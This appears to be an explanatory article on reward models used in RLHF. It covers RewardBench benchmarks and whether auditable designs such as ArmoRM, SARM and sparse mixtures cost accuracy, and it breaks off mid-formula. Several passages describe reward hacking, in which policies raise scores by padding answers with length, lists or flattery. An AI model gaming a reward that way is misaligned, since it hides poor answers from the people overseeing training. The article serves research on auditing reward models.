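# Auditable versus higher-scoring reward models: what transparency costs and who pays

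## Reward models and what it takes to audit one

A reward model is a program that scores answers by how much people would like them. AI companies use reward models to train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model, called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The policy therefore tends to produce more of whatever the reward model scores highly, whether or not anyone meant to encourage it.

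Most reward models output a single score without explaining it. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of the field, describes them as black boxes. A smaller group of designs lets people see part of why an answer received its score, but a developer who picks one may have to accept a lower benchmark score, higher costs or a worse chatbot.

### How a reward model learns

Reward models are trained on comparisons. A labeller reads a prompt and two answers, then picks the better answer. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting data as trios of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. Engineers then copy an existing language model, replace the layers that would output the next word with a layer that outputs a single number, and train the copy to score the chosen answer above the rejected one as often as possible.

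The link between numbers and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(a) is the score of answer a and r(b) the score of answer b, then

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose answer a scores 2.0 and answer b scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that a labeller would pick a over b 82% of the time. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%.

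Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the labeller's choice. If the labeller picked a, the penalty is 0.20. If the labeller picked b, it is 1.70, and the training procedure shifts the model's weights to bring the two scores closer together or reverse them. Training repeats this over many pairs. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on one collection of 80,000 pairs and another of 270,000. OpenAI's GPT-4o made the judgements in the larger collection, so "human preference" does not always accurately describe what a reward model has learned.

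The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change the prediction. A score of 2.0 therefore means nothing by itself and can't be compared with a 2.0 from another reward model.

Developers use the scores in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) updates the policy's weights to raise future scores. In best-of-N selection, the policy's weights stay fixed. The policy writes N answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. If four answers score 0.3, 1.9, −0.4 and 1.1, the user gets the second. Developers also use best-of-N to pick good answers for further training. Because both methods favour high-scoring answers, they also favour any kind of answer that the reward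 model overrates.

### What the single number hides

In his course lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, Nathan Lambert, who led the work on RewardBench, says a reward model's single score has to combine helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the labeller's culture and the interface the labeller used. Nobody can separate these factors again by looking at the score alone.

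*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) includes two answers about the health benefits of exercise. The short one names three benefits in ten words: a healthier heart, stronger muscles and less stress. The long one uses 41 words to cover the same three, with phrases like "muscular fortification through resistance training", and adds little except a suggestion to jog or cycle for half an hour a day. If a scalar reward model, which outputs a single number, gave the short answer 1.1 and the long answer 1.9, the formula would turn that gap into a 69% chance that people prefer the long one. The same two scores could come from a model that rewarded the advice about jogging, one that rewarded technical vocabulary, or one that mostly rewarded length.

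Bharadwaj and colleagues built pairs like this for five features (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness), with 100 pairs per feature and three human judgements on each pair. They used the pairs to test four reward models and three chatbots acting as judges. The models picked the padded answer 60.1% of the time and, across all five features, went against the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The second figure is more informative, because people sometimes want the longer answer too. The features also correlated positively with a reward model's choices (+0.36) and slightly negatively with people's (−0.12).

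The training data partly explains this. When only one of two answers used a list, labellers chose it 65.5% of the time. That preference is modest and often reasonable, but it is strong enough for a reward model to learn as a general rule.

Such a rule of thumb can then drive a policy's training. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and Xu (2023) studied three RLHF settings and found that the policies had raised their rewards largely by writing longer answers. Rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement from RLHF. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that a policy earns high scores through flaws in the reward model rather than through better answers.

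To find the length bias, somebody had to suspect it, write the test pairs and pay people to judge them, so a bias that nobody suspected would go undetected.

### Four ways to get an audit

An auditable reward model is designed so that a person can see which considerations produced a score. Developers can name the considerations in advance, as in a multi-attribute reward model, which scores qualities such as correctness or safety separately and then combines the scores. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026), for example, sorts 25 written criteria into five such qualities and averages the five scores. Developers can also split the scorer into small parts that each respond to few things. One way to do this is with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a few active features, many of which a person can name. Another is a mixture-of-experts reward model, which has several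 scoring heads and a router that weights them according to the prompt. A third approach is to use a generative judge, a language model that gives its verdict as text, and have it write out its reasons or grade against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the reward as the weighted sum of the criteria's scores. Finally, developers can keep the scalar model and explain it after training. The software *reward-lens* (2026) traces a finished model's score back to its internal components, while the method *RewardExplainer* (2026) proposes a reason and then tests it by editing the feature it names into and out of the answers.

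Explaining a reward model's scores after training does not change the model, so strictly speaking it is a substitute for making the model auditable. The other approaches change how the model works, which is why they can reduce its accuracy.

Auditable reward models vary a good deal in how much they let a person see. *Sailing by the Stars* points out that named attributes reveal only the dimensions somebody thought to name, and that nobody has yet established how faithfully a judge's written reasons match its scoring. Researchers often describe an expert by the prompts that the router sends to it, but *Beyond Routing Weights* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) observes that this shows where the expert works, not which answers it favours. An expert that handles cooking questions could still favour longer answers. Because "auditable" covers a range, any reported disadvantage of an auditable model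 is worth weighing against how much of its scoring a person can actually check.

### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

Most published claims about what a reward model loses by being auditable rest on static accuracy, which is how often the model picks the right answer on a fixed test set. Two test sets dominate, both from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle.

| | RewardBench (2024) | RewardBench 2 (2025) |
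|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 2,985, plus older test sets | 1,865 |
| Answers per prompt | One right, one wrong | One right, three wrong; several right in Ties |
| Score by guessing | 50% | 25%, except in Ties |
| Parts (prompts) | Chat (358), Chat Hard (456), Safety (740), Reasoning (1,431), Prior Sets | Factuality (475), Precise Instruction Following (160), Math (183), Safety (450), Focus (495), Ties (102) |
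| Overall score | Average of the parts, with Prior Sets at half weight | Plain average of the six domains |

A typical item in the first RewardBench pairs working code with a buggy version. The reward model scores each separately and earns the point if the working code scores higher. The Chat Hard section contains trick questions and answers that look good but address a slightly different request. Safety tests whether the model scores refusals of dangerous requests above compliance, and helpful answers above needless refusals. Prior Sets collects test data from older preference datasets, and it gets half weight because those datasets are noisy. One model in the original results, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, scored 99.4 on Chat, 65.1 on Chat Hard, 87.8 on Safety, 86.4 on Reasoning and 74.9 on Prior Sets, for an overall score of 83.6.

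Leading models scored 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Malik and colleagues took about 70% of its prompts from real conversations that no earlier benchmark had used. Its Factuality domain tests for invented or mistaken claims, Precise Instruction Following tests for obedience to constraints such as avoiding the letter u, and Focus tests for staying on topic. The Ties domain uses prompts with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow," which has seven. A reward model does well on Ties if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gaps among right answers are no larger than the gap between right and wrong answers.

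Because the six domains count equally, each prompt in a small domain affects the overall score more than a prompt in a large one. Raising the overall score by one point takes about ten more correct answers in Precise Instruction Following, but about thirty in Focus. By a rough calculation that treats the prompts as independent, an overall score in the seventies has a standard error of a little over one point, so a one-point difference between two models on RewardBench 2 may well be due to chance.

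Both leaderboards rank by accuracy, and their documentation on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site that hosts them, describes no measure of inspectability. The closest thing is the first leaderboard's label for model type, such as "Sequence Classifier", "Custom Classifier" or "Generative", which records how a model produces its score. A reader might infer from the "Generative" label that a judge could have written out reasons, but not whether it did. The "Custom Classifier" label covers unusual architectures of every kind, inspectable or not. Yet in the launch announcement, *RewardBench* (2024), Ai2 hoped for "a better understanding of the opaque techniques used for alignment".

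Accuracy also doesn't show whether a reward model picked the right answer for the right reason. In one of the easy chat subsets of the first RewardBench, the right answers average 2,283 characters and the wrong ones 646, so a scorer that only counted characters would do well. The same scorer would fail subsets where the right answers are shorter, such as an adversarial set where they average 735 characters and the wrong ones 1,623. But a reward model that relies on length only somewhat still gets full credit whenever the longer answer is the right one. Lambert calls accuracy of this kind "a proxy for a proxy", because what developers ultimately want is a good policy.

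The first leaderboard is now frozen, with a warning that many of its top models had trained on contaminated data.

### The transparency tax

The transparency tax is what a developer gives up in accuracy, money or training results by using an auditable reward model instead of the best opaque one. In benchmark points, it is the opaque model's score minus the auditable model's, so it is negative if the auditable model scores higher.

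Using leaderboard scores to measure how much performance a reward model loses by being auditable is risky, because the entries differ in much more than auditability. Malik and colleagues trained a large set of ordinary scalar reward models, none of them auditable, and reported the best run for each combination of ingredients. Starting from the language model Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, they reached 64.5 on RewardBench 2 with one collection of preference data and 73.3 after adding a second. With both collections, switching the starting model from Tulu 3 8B SFT to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct raised the score from 68.2 to 72.8. If one model in either pair had been auditable, a reader could have wrongly credited or blamed auditability for a difference of about nine or five points.

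A matched comparison avoids this by giving two reward models the same base model and training data, so that only the auditable design differs. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, ran one on mixture-of-experts reward models. They fixed the architecture, base model and data, and changed only the training objective, to push the experts towards distinct specialities. Accuracy on a set of human preferences from online forums fell from 72.9% to 70.2%. A plain scalar model on the same base scored 70.7%. So even a matched comparison gives two estimates of the accuracy lost, 2.7 points or 0.5, depending on which opaque model a developer would otherwise have used.

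A matched comparison isolates how much an auditable design lowers scores, but a lab choosing a reward model compares the best of each kind that it can get. If most of the effort and the best data have gone into scalar models, the lab could give up more by choosing an auditable model than any matched comparison shows.

The word "tax" comes from "alignment tax", a phrase Wiktionary traces to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano meant the capability one gives up by insisting on an AI system that robustly tries to do what its user wants. In the same year, *The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) independently used "price" for the predictive accuracy lost by making statistical models understandable. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell,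 Bai and colleagues, 2021), from Anthropic, measured the alignment tax by giving language models a long prompt of example conversations to make them behave better, then checking whether their coding got worse. It did for small models, but hardly at all for large ones. According to OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, the size of the tax matters because a high one gives people a reason to use the unaligned model.

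LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference page on a forum where much of this discussion took place, counts developer time and extra computing as part of the tax, along with lost capability. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike separates lost performance from development costs and from delay before release. He suggests converting lost performance into money by working out how much extra computing would recover it. If a model has to write two answers and keep the better one to make up the loss, the tax is 100%.

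The transparency tax divides in a similar way. Part of it can be lost static accuracy, as in the half-point and 2.7-point losses above. Another part is money spent on computing and data. A generative judge that writes a paragraph before each verdict uses more computing than a scalar model that outputs one number. A multi-attribute model may need people to rate each quality separately, and Lambert puts a typical contract for human preference data at about $500,000. The rest is the effect on the policy, which could be good or bad and is hard to predict from a benchmark. An auditable reward model that loses a point of accuracy might train a worse chatbot, or it might let somebody notice in time that the policy was earning its reward by padding its answers.

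## The case that auditable reward models lose nothing

On the most optimistic view, a well-designed auditable reward model scores at least as high as an opaque one. Two published designs, ArmoRM and SARM, seem to support this. The idea that a model can be transparent without performing worse is older than reward models.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often a myth. One of her examples was COMPAS, proprietary software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS can draw on more than 130 facts about a person, but a short list of rules did about as well. The rules predict a new arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to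 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences.

Rudin also gave a general reason to expect such cases. Many different models usually fit the same data about equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple enough to understand. She added that people who understand a model can spot mistakes in its data, and that fixing them makes the next version more accurate.

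The statistician Leo Breiman had taken the opposing view in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). He gave single decision trees, which a person can read from top to bottom, an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, got an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. Breiman concluded that accuracy generally requires more complex methods. He knew that many models can fit the same data equally well, but took this as a reason to distrust the explanation any one of them suggests.

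Rudin's claim is strongest for data that already comes in meaningful columns, such as age or number of offences. A reward model reads raw text, so it has to turn the text into meaningful quantities before a simple formula can combine them. In ArmoRM and SARM, a large neural network produces those quantities, and only the last step, combining them into a score, is simple enough for a person to follow.

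### Scoring named qualities

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, introduced ArmoRM, which scores an answer on 19 named objectives, including helpfulness, correctness, truthfulness, safety and code readability. They had reason to hope this would improve accuracy as well as transparency. Many preference datasets start as ratings from 1 to 5, which engineers then reduce to a label for which of two answers was better. A pair rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. ArmoRM learns from the original ratings, which preserve how far apart the two answers were.

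The model computes a score in four steps:

1. A language model with 8 billion parameters reads the prompt and the answer and represents them as a long list of numbers. Its weights come from an ordinary scalar reward model, and they stay frozen.
2. A linear layer turns that list into 19 ratings, one per objective.
3. A correction subtracts some of the verbosity rating from each of the other ratings. Most of the ratings rise with verbosity, so without this step the final score would favour long answers.
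4. A small gating network reads the prompt alone and gives each objective a weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. A prompt that invites a dangerous answer should put a lot of weight on safety, and a maths question should put little.

In symbols, if rᵢ is the rating on objective i, v the verbosity rating and gᵢ the weight, then

corrected rating r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢv, and score = g₁r′₁ + g₂r′₂ + … + g₁₉r′₁₉.

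Wang and colleagues set each λᵢ so that the corrected rating no longer correlated with verbosity across a reference dataset.

The two answers about exercise from the previous section show how this works, using made-up numbers. Suppose the gate puts all its weight on three objectives, and the verbosity rating is 0.30 for the short answer and 0.90 for the long one.

| Objective | Weight | λ | Short answer, rating | Short answer, corrected | Long answer, rating | Long answer, corrected |
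|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Correctness | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Safety | 0.1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

The correction turns a 0.06 win for the long answer into a win of about 0.16 for the short answer, of which 0.12 comes from helpfulness and 0.04 from correctness. The correction could easily be too harsh, because it removes the link with length only on average, and some long answers need their length. Someone who thinks it is too harsh can see exactly where to change it.

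On the first RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, the scalar model that supplied its frozen weights, scored 83.6, and a reward model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. ArmoRM improved most on the scalar model in Chat Hard (11.7 points) and Reasoning (10.9 points), but scored 2.5 points lower in Chat. It needed little extra computing, since a CPU could fit the linear layer and a single GPU could train the gate.

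The comparison with the scalar model is the relevant one for judging whether transparency lowers scores. The near-tie with the 340-billion-parameter model is weak evidence on that question because that model is also a multi-attribute design, but it shows that a small auditable model can nearly match a much larger one.

### How much of the gain came from extra data

ArmoRM had a second round of training that the scalar model did not. Dorka (2024) reused ArmoRM's recipe in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* and listed the datasets, which hold nearly 600,000 rated examples for the linear layer and roughly a million preference pairs for the gate. About 80,000 of the pairs come from an OpenAI collection of step-by-step maths solutions, which also supplied 447 of the 1,431 Reasoning prompts in RewardBench. Training on similar problems may explain some of the jump in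 the Reasoning score. Wang and colleagues did not report a comparison with matched training.

An experiment with URM, another multi-attribute model, gives a better idea of what the named qualities contribute. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) started from two finished scalar reward models and trained each to predict the attribute ratings in the HelpSteer2 dataset. Only one of the scalar models had already trained on HelpSteer2. The other was the model that ArmoRM also started from.

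| RewardBench score, without Prior Sets | Base that had seen HelpSteer2 | Base that had not |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 92.5 | 84.4 |
| With plain attribute ratings | 92.0 | 88.3 |
| Full URM | 92.9 | 89.9 |

Predicting the ratings raised the score by 3.9 points when the ratings were new, but the score fell by half a point when the scalar model had already seen the data. This suggests that much of ArmoRM's advantage came from its data, and that naming the qualities had a small effect either way.

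The full URM recovered the half-point and a little more. It predicts a range for each attribute instead of one value, and Lou and colleagues also averaged the weights of two separately trained copies, which a developer could do with an opaque model too. The half-point itself is uncertain because the stronger scalar model was trained on pairs that overlapped with RewardBench's test prompts. That model's score of 92.5 may be inflated, and further training may simply have erased some memorized test answers.

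RewardBench 2 is a cleaner test because most of its prompts were new. ArmoRM scored 66.5, ranking 23rd of the 25 models in Malik and colleagues' main table. GRM, an opaque model of the same size and generation, scored 67.7. The table doesn't include the scalar model ArmoRM started from, so we can't tell from it whether the 5.4-point gain carried over.

Other multi-attribute models did much better. QRM, Dorka's extension of ArmoRM, came second with 76.7, and URM came ninth with 73.9. QRM predicts 19 points along the range of likely values for each attribute, so its output can reflect disagreement among people about an answer. URM and the released versions of QRM build on scalar models from the AI company Skywork that are also in the table, so each can be compared with the opaque model it was built from. Dorka started the larger QRM from a Skywork model with 27 billion parameters and the smaller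 one from a model with 8 billion.

| Multi-attribute model | Score on RewardBench 2 | Score of its scalar starting model | Transparency tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRM, 27 billion parameters | 76.7 | 75.3 | −1.4 |
| URM, 8 billion | 73.9 | 73.1 | −0.8 |
| QRM, 8 billion | 70.7 | 71.7 | 1.0 |

Two of the three auditable models scored higher than the opaque models they started from and one scored lower, all by margins that could be due to chance. These comparisons still aren't fully matched, because each auditable model had some further training. But they are the best support for the claim that a multi-attribute model loses nothing on a benchmark, and they involve models near the top of the table.

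URM also shows that a good benchmark score does not guarantee a good policy. When Lou and colleagues used it to rank a policy's answers for further training, the policy got worse. They attributed this to the policy writing many answers unlike those URM had trained on. When they kept only the half of the answer pairs that URM was most certain about, the policy outperformed one trained with a reward model made to suit that policy. A scalar model that gives one number and no range couldn't have supported this filtering by itself.

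### What the named qualities reveal

A multi-attribute model may keep its accuracy because it changes little in the opaque model it is built on. ArmoRM, URM and QRM each start from a finished opaque reward model and add a thin layer that produces the named ratings. An auditor learns that an answer scored highly on helpfulness, but not what made it look helpful. If the underlying network doesn't distinguish confidence from correctness, the correctness rating will be wrong too, and the auditor will be less likely to suspect the error because the rating is labelled "correctness".

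Some of ArmoRM's labels also carry very little information. Four of the 19 objectives in Dorka's list are general verdicts, such as "overall quality" and "overall score". When the gate puts most of its weight on those, an auditor learns hardly more from the breakdown than from a single number. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) adds that some objectives repeat one another, and that nobody tested whether the individual ratings were accurate.

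Laguna and colleagues' alternative is a concept-bottleneck reward model, which first predicts a fixed set of concepts and then computes the score from those alone. They chose ten concepts, including helpfulness, coherence and honesty, and had GPT-4o judge which of two answers was better on each. Because labelling every concept for every pair is expensive, they used the model to estimate which labels it would learn most from, and collected those 320 at a time. The model learned the concepts faster than with randomly chosen labels, and its accuracy on overall preferences stayed about the same.

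That result can't show whether the bottleneck reduces performance. Laguna and colleagues compared ways of choosing labels but did not train an opaque model as a baseline. They also computed the overall preferences as a weighted sum of the ten concept scores, so a model restricted to those concepts loses no relevant information. Real preferences may depend on things outside the ten concepts.

### Scoring features found inside the model

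A sparse autoencoder avoids the need to choose qualities in advance. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used one to build SARM in two stages.

In the first stage, they ran about a billion words and word fragments of web text through a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. They recorded its activity halfway up the network at the end of each sentence, then trained the autoencoder to rewrite that activity using 65,536 features, of which only 192 can be active at once. In the second stage, they discarded the upper half of the network, froze the autoencoder and attached a linear head to its features. They trained the head and the lower half of the network on 80,000 preference pairs, in the same way as a scalar reward model. The score is

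score = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … ,

where zᵢ is how strongly feature i is active and wᵢ is its weight. Only the active features contribute, so every score breaks down into at most 192 parts.

Zhang and colleagues named each feature by collecting texts that activated it and asking GPT-4o to describe what the texts had in common. A feature described as "calculations and programming" has a weight of +0.00080, and one described as "harmful actions and advice" has a weight of −0.00088. At an activation strength of 10, the first adds 0.0080 to the score and the second subtracts 0.0088. Developers can also edit the weights. When the team changed the weight of one safety feature, SARM's scores for safe answers to risky prompts rose, while its other scores hardly moved.

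The feature names need checking, though. The feature "ethical considerations" responds to a warning never to ask for sensitive information by email, but also to "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." Its weight is positive, so SARM may be rewarding a stock closing line as if it were ethical. Another feature, "derogatory and offensive", responds to a joke about nationalities in a bar and to advice on living under a false name. An auditor would need to read the examples as well as the names to notice these problems and have a specific suspicion to test.

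SARM doesn't need people to rate answers on each quality separately, which removes ArmoRM's main labelling cost. It also needs little extra computing. Training the autoencoder took 40 hours of graphics-card time on consumer hardware, according to the extended version of the paper, *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025). Fewer active features make a score easier to read, and in the same version's test on a smaller SARM, cutting them from 144 to 48 lowered the RewardBench 2 score from 62.5 to 62.0. The team concedes that the features aren't guaranteed to match concepts people care about.

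The full-size SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a scalar Skywork model trained on the same 80,000 pairs. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size, SARM's score fell to 68.4. They concluded that interpretability had not reduced quality.

The 1.8-point lead over the Skywork model is weak evidence for that conclusion. Zhang and colleagues copied the Skywork score from the public leaderboard instead of retraining the model under their own conditions. SARM made three passes over the data, and Malik and colleagues found that more than one pass can help an ordinary reward model. The original and revised versions of the Skywork model have the same design but differ by 1.4 points. Other researchers who retrained SARM got a weaker result.

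The comparison with the random layer shows only that trained features are better than random ones. To measure how much performance the autoencoder loses, the team would have had to compare the trained features with no autoencoder at all, by attaching the linear head directly to the network's halfway point.

Zhang and colleagues also called SARM's 73.6 the best overall score of all the models. Their table leaves out nine higher entries in the RewardBench 2 paper, the highest being Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash at 77.2. Three of the nine are general-purpose chatbots acting as judges, four are scalar models with 27 or 70 billion parameters, and the other two are URM and the larger QRM. The omission undermines SARM's claim to first place but weakens the general case for auditable models less. Among that paper's scalar models of about 8 billion parameters, the best scored 73.1, and SARM matched it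 with roughly half the network.

### A matched test of sparse features

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the kind of comparison in *SparseRM* that is missing for SARM. They kept a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model frozen and took an existing autoencoder for one of its layers, then picked 128 features that were active more often in good answers and 128 that were active more often in bad ones. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the model's internal activity. SparseRM measures how far an answer's activity points along each direction, and a small network turns those measurements into a score. For the opaque version, the team trained a small network on the layer's full activity.

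They tested both on two sets of safety questions, SafeRLHF and Red-Teaming, and on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite answers based on common misconceptions. They also tried random directions and the strengths of the selected features as inputs.

| Accuracy (%) | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activity (opaque) | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| Selected directions (SparseRM) | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
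| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Feature strengths | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |

SparseRM scored at most 0.3 points below the opaque version, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Policies trained with its help scored 0.3 to 1.2 points higher than those trained with the opaque model. Liu and colleagues think the selected directions are more reliable when the policy writes answers unlike the training data, but these gains are also small enough to be due to chance.

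This result appears to be the strongest evidence that reward models can be made auditable without losing accuracy, but the tasks were narrow. Random directions also did nearly as well as the selected ones, so most of the accuracy came from the frozen language model rather than from the choice of directions.

SparseRM is also harder to read than SARM. Nearly all of its 256 measurements are nonzero for every answer, and the small network can combine them in ways that don't break down into separate contributions. The feature strengths are easier to audit, because most are zero and the rest show which features are active in an answer. But in this experiment, using them lowered scores by 2.3, 1.9 and 2.2 points relative to the opaque version, while the version that was harder to audit lost almost nothing.

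## The case that the loss is small, real and repaid elsewhere

A loss of about two points, like SparseRM's with its more readable inputs, matters less if the same design makes a reward model better at something else. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (June 2026), Wang and colleagues accept that a mixture-of-experts reward model loses some accuracy when it is made auditable, but argue that it then adapts much better to people whose preferences differ from the average.

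### Training the experts to specialise

In a mixture-of-experts reward model, the experts are small scoring heads on top of a shared language model, and the router sets their weights from the prompt. With K experts,

score = π₁r₁ + π₂r₂ + … + π_K r_K,

where rₖ is the score from expert k and πₖ is its weight. The weights add up to 1. ArmoRM combines its scores in much the same way, but its heads learned from ratings of named qualities. Here the experts learn from ordinary preference pairs, and nobody tells them what to specialise in.

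Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, developed the version that Wang and colleagues reuse. They wanted reward models that could serve people with different tastes, and argued mathematically that a single Bradley–Terry score has an error that training can't remove when preferences come from several such groups. In their method, each expert predicts the labeller's choice separately, and the router's weights average the predictions:

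P(a preferred to b) = π₁ sigmoid(r₁(a) − r₁(b)) + … + π_K sigmoid(r_K(a) − r_K(b)).

Experts trained this way can specialise, but they mostly don't. Wang and colleagues found that the router gave every expert nearly the same weight on every prompt, so an auditor would learn almost nothing from the weights. They added three terms to the training loss to change this.

| Added term | Formula | What it discourages |
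|---|---|---|
| Sparse routing | H(π) / log K, averaged over prompts | Spreading one prompt over many experts |
| Balanced use | −H(π̄) / log K, where π̄ is the average of π over a batch of prompts | Sending every prompt to the same expert |
| Diverse experts | corr(Δᵢ, Δⱼ)², averaged over all pairs of experts | Experts that prefer the same answers |

H is the entropy, −(π₁ log π₁ + … + π_K log π_K), which measures how evenly the weights are spread. Dividing it by log K puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. Δᵢ is the gap between expert i's scores for the chosen answer and the rejected one.

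The first two terms have to be used together. Suppose there are two experts and two prompts. If the router splits both prompts evenly between the experts, the sparse-routing term is 1, its worst value. If it sends both prompts to the first expert, that term drops to 0, but the balanced-use term rises from −1 to 0, its worst value. Only a router that sends one prompt to each expert gets the best value on both terms. When Wang and colleagues used sparse routing without balanced use, the router sent everything to one expert.

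The training loss adds the terms, weighted by 0.5, 0.5 and 2, to the usual preference loss. The resulting sparse mixture uses the same frozen 3-billion-parameter base model as the ordinary mixture in the matched comparison.

### How much accuracy the sparse mixture loses

The first test used preference data from Reddit, in which each pair is two replies to the same post. Wang and colleagues sorted forums into four categories (academic, professional, cooking and fiction) and trained on 36,000 pairs from them without giving the models these labels. With five experts, the sparse mixture had at least one expert for each category, while the ordinary mixture covered two-thirds of the categories on average.

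Expert purity is the percentage of an expert's 50 highest-weighted test prompts that belong to its main category. It rose from 60.8% in the ordinary mixture to 84.8% in the sparse one. The sparse mixture's experts also beat the average expert by 5.6 points on their own subjects, whereas those in the ordinary mixture were 0.4 points worse than average.

Some of the routing is sensible. One Reddit user asked whether cracking garlic ten minutes before cooking causes a chemical reaction that improves the taste. The router put 88% of the weight on the cooking expert and 12% on an academic one.

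Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on two other datasets. Preference-700K merges many public collections of preference pairs, and LMArena contains votes by people comparing chatbots.

| Training data | Single head | Ordinary mixture | Sparse mixture | Tax against ordinary mixture | Tax against single head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 70.71 | 72.88 | 70.18 | 2.70 | 0.53 |
| Preference-700K | 83.52 | 84.82 | 83.78 | 1.04 | −0.26 |
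| LMArena | 64.56 | 61.10 | 60.22 | 0.88 | 4.34 |

The comparison with the ordinary mixture isolates the loss caused by the three terms. The comparison with the single head, a scalar reward model, looks favourable on the first two datasets and bad on LMArena. The ordinary mixture also did much worse than the single head on LMArena, so most of the loss there came from using a mixture rather than from the three terms.

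The 2.7-point loss on Reddit is less certain than it looks. The test has 1,497 pairs, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and results also vary between training runs. The Reddit figures in the table are averages over three runs. In a separate set of single runs, the ordinary mixture scored 70.67 and the sparse one 69.62, a loss of about one point.

Those single runs also suggest that the accuracy loss comes from the diversity term. With sparse and balanced routing but no diversity term, accuracy was 71.4%, so the routing changes caused no measurable loss. But the experts were still near-copies of one another, and purity was only 43%. Adding the diversity term at full strength raised purity to 86% and lowered accuracy to 69.6%. The drop in accuracy makes sense because two experts that rely on the same useful signal will tend to have correlated score gaps, which the term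 penalises.

Wang and colleagues blame the router instead. The loss was concentrated in academic and professional questions, where the most accurate expert often didn't get the most weight. In one run, the expert that handled most fiction questions was also the most accurate on academic ones, but received only 24% of the weight there. A router would have to distinguish between questions within each of the four categories to recover the loss. Sending every question to the most accurate expert for its category would have given an accuracy of about 69%, slightly below what the model achieved.

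On preference-700K, with 20 experts, a language model described each expert based on the prompts where that expert had the most weight. One expert, described as "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem", beat the average expert by 32 points on its prompts. Others are less useful to an auditor. Three of the 20 handle requests for advice and activate on nearly the same prompts. The description of another expert, about software engineering, correlated negatively with the prompts that the router sent to it. Five human annotators still found the sparse mixture's groups of prompts more coherent than those of the other mixtures.

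### Adapting to new preferences

To test adaptation, Wang and colleagues used a dataset from *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). It has more than 20,000 examples, written by GPT-4 Turbo, in which the better answer depends on a stated criterion. One prompt is a request for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first answer is better if the reader wants nutritional facts and history, and the second is better if the reader wants to know about the effect on the food industry. In a small check, people agreed with at least 95% of the labels.

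Wang and colleagues took the models they had trained on general preferences and tried to adapt them to one criterion at a time, such as humour or scientific rigour, using 50 examples. They froze the experts and changed only the router, with a method called Hedge that Shen and colleagues had also used. For each example, Hedge computes

new weight of expert k ∝ old weight × exp(−lossₖ / τ),

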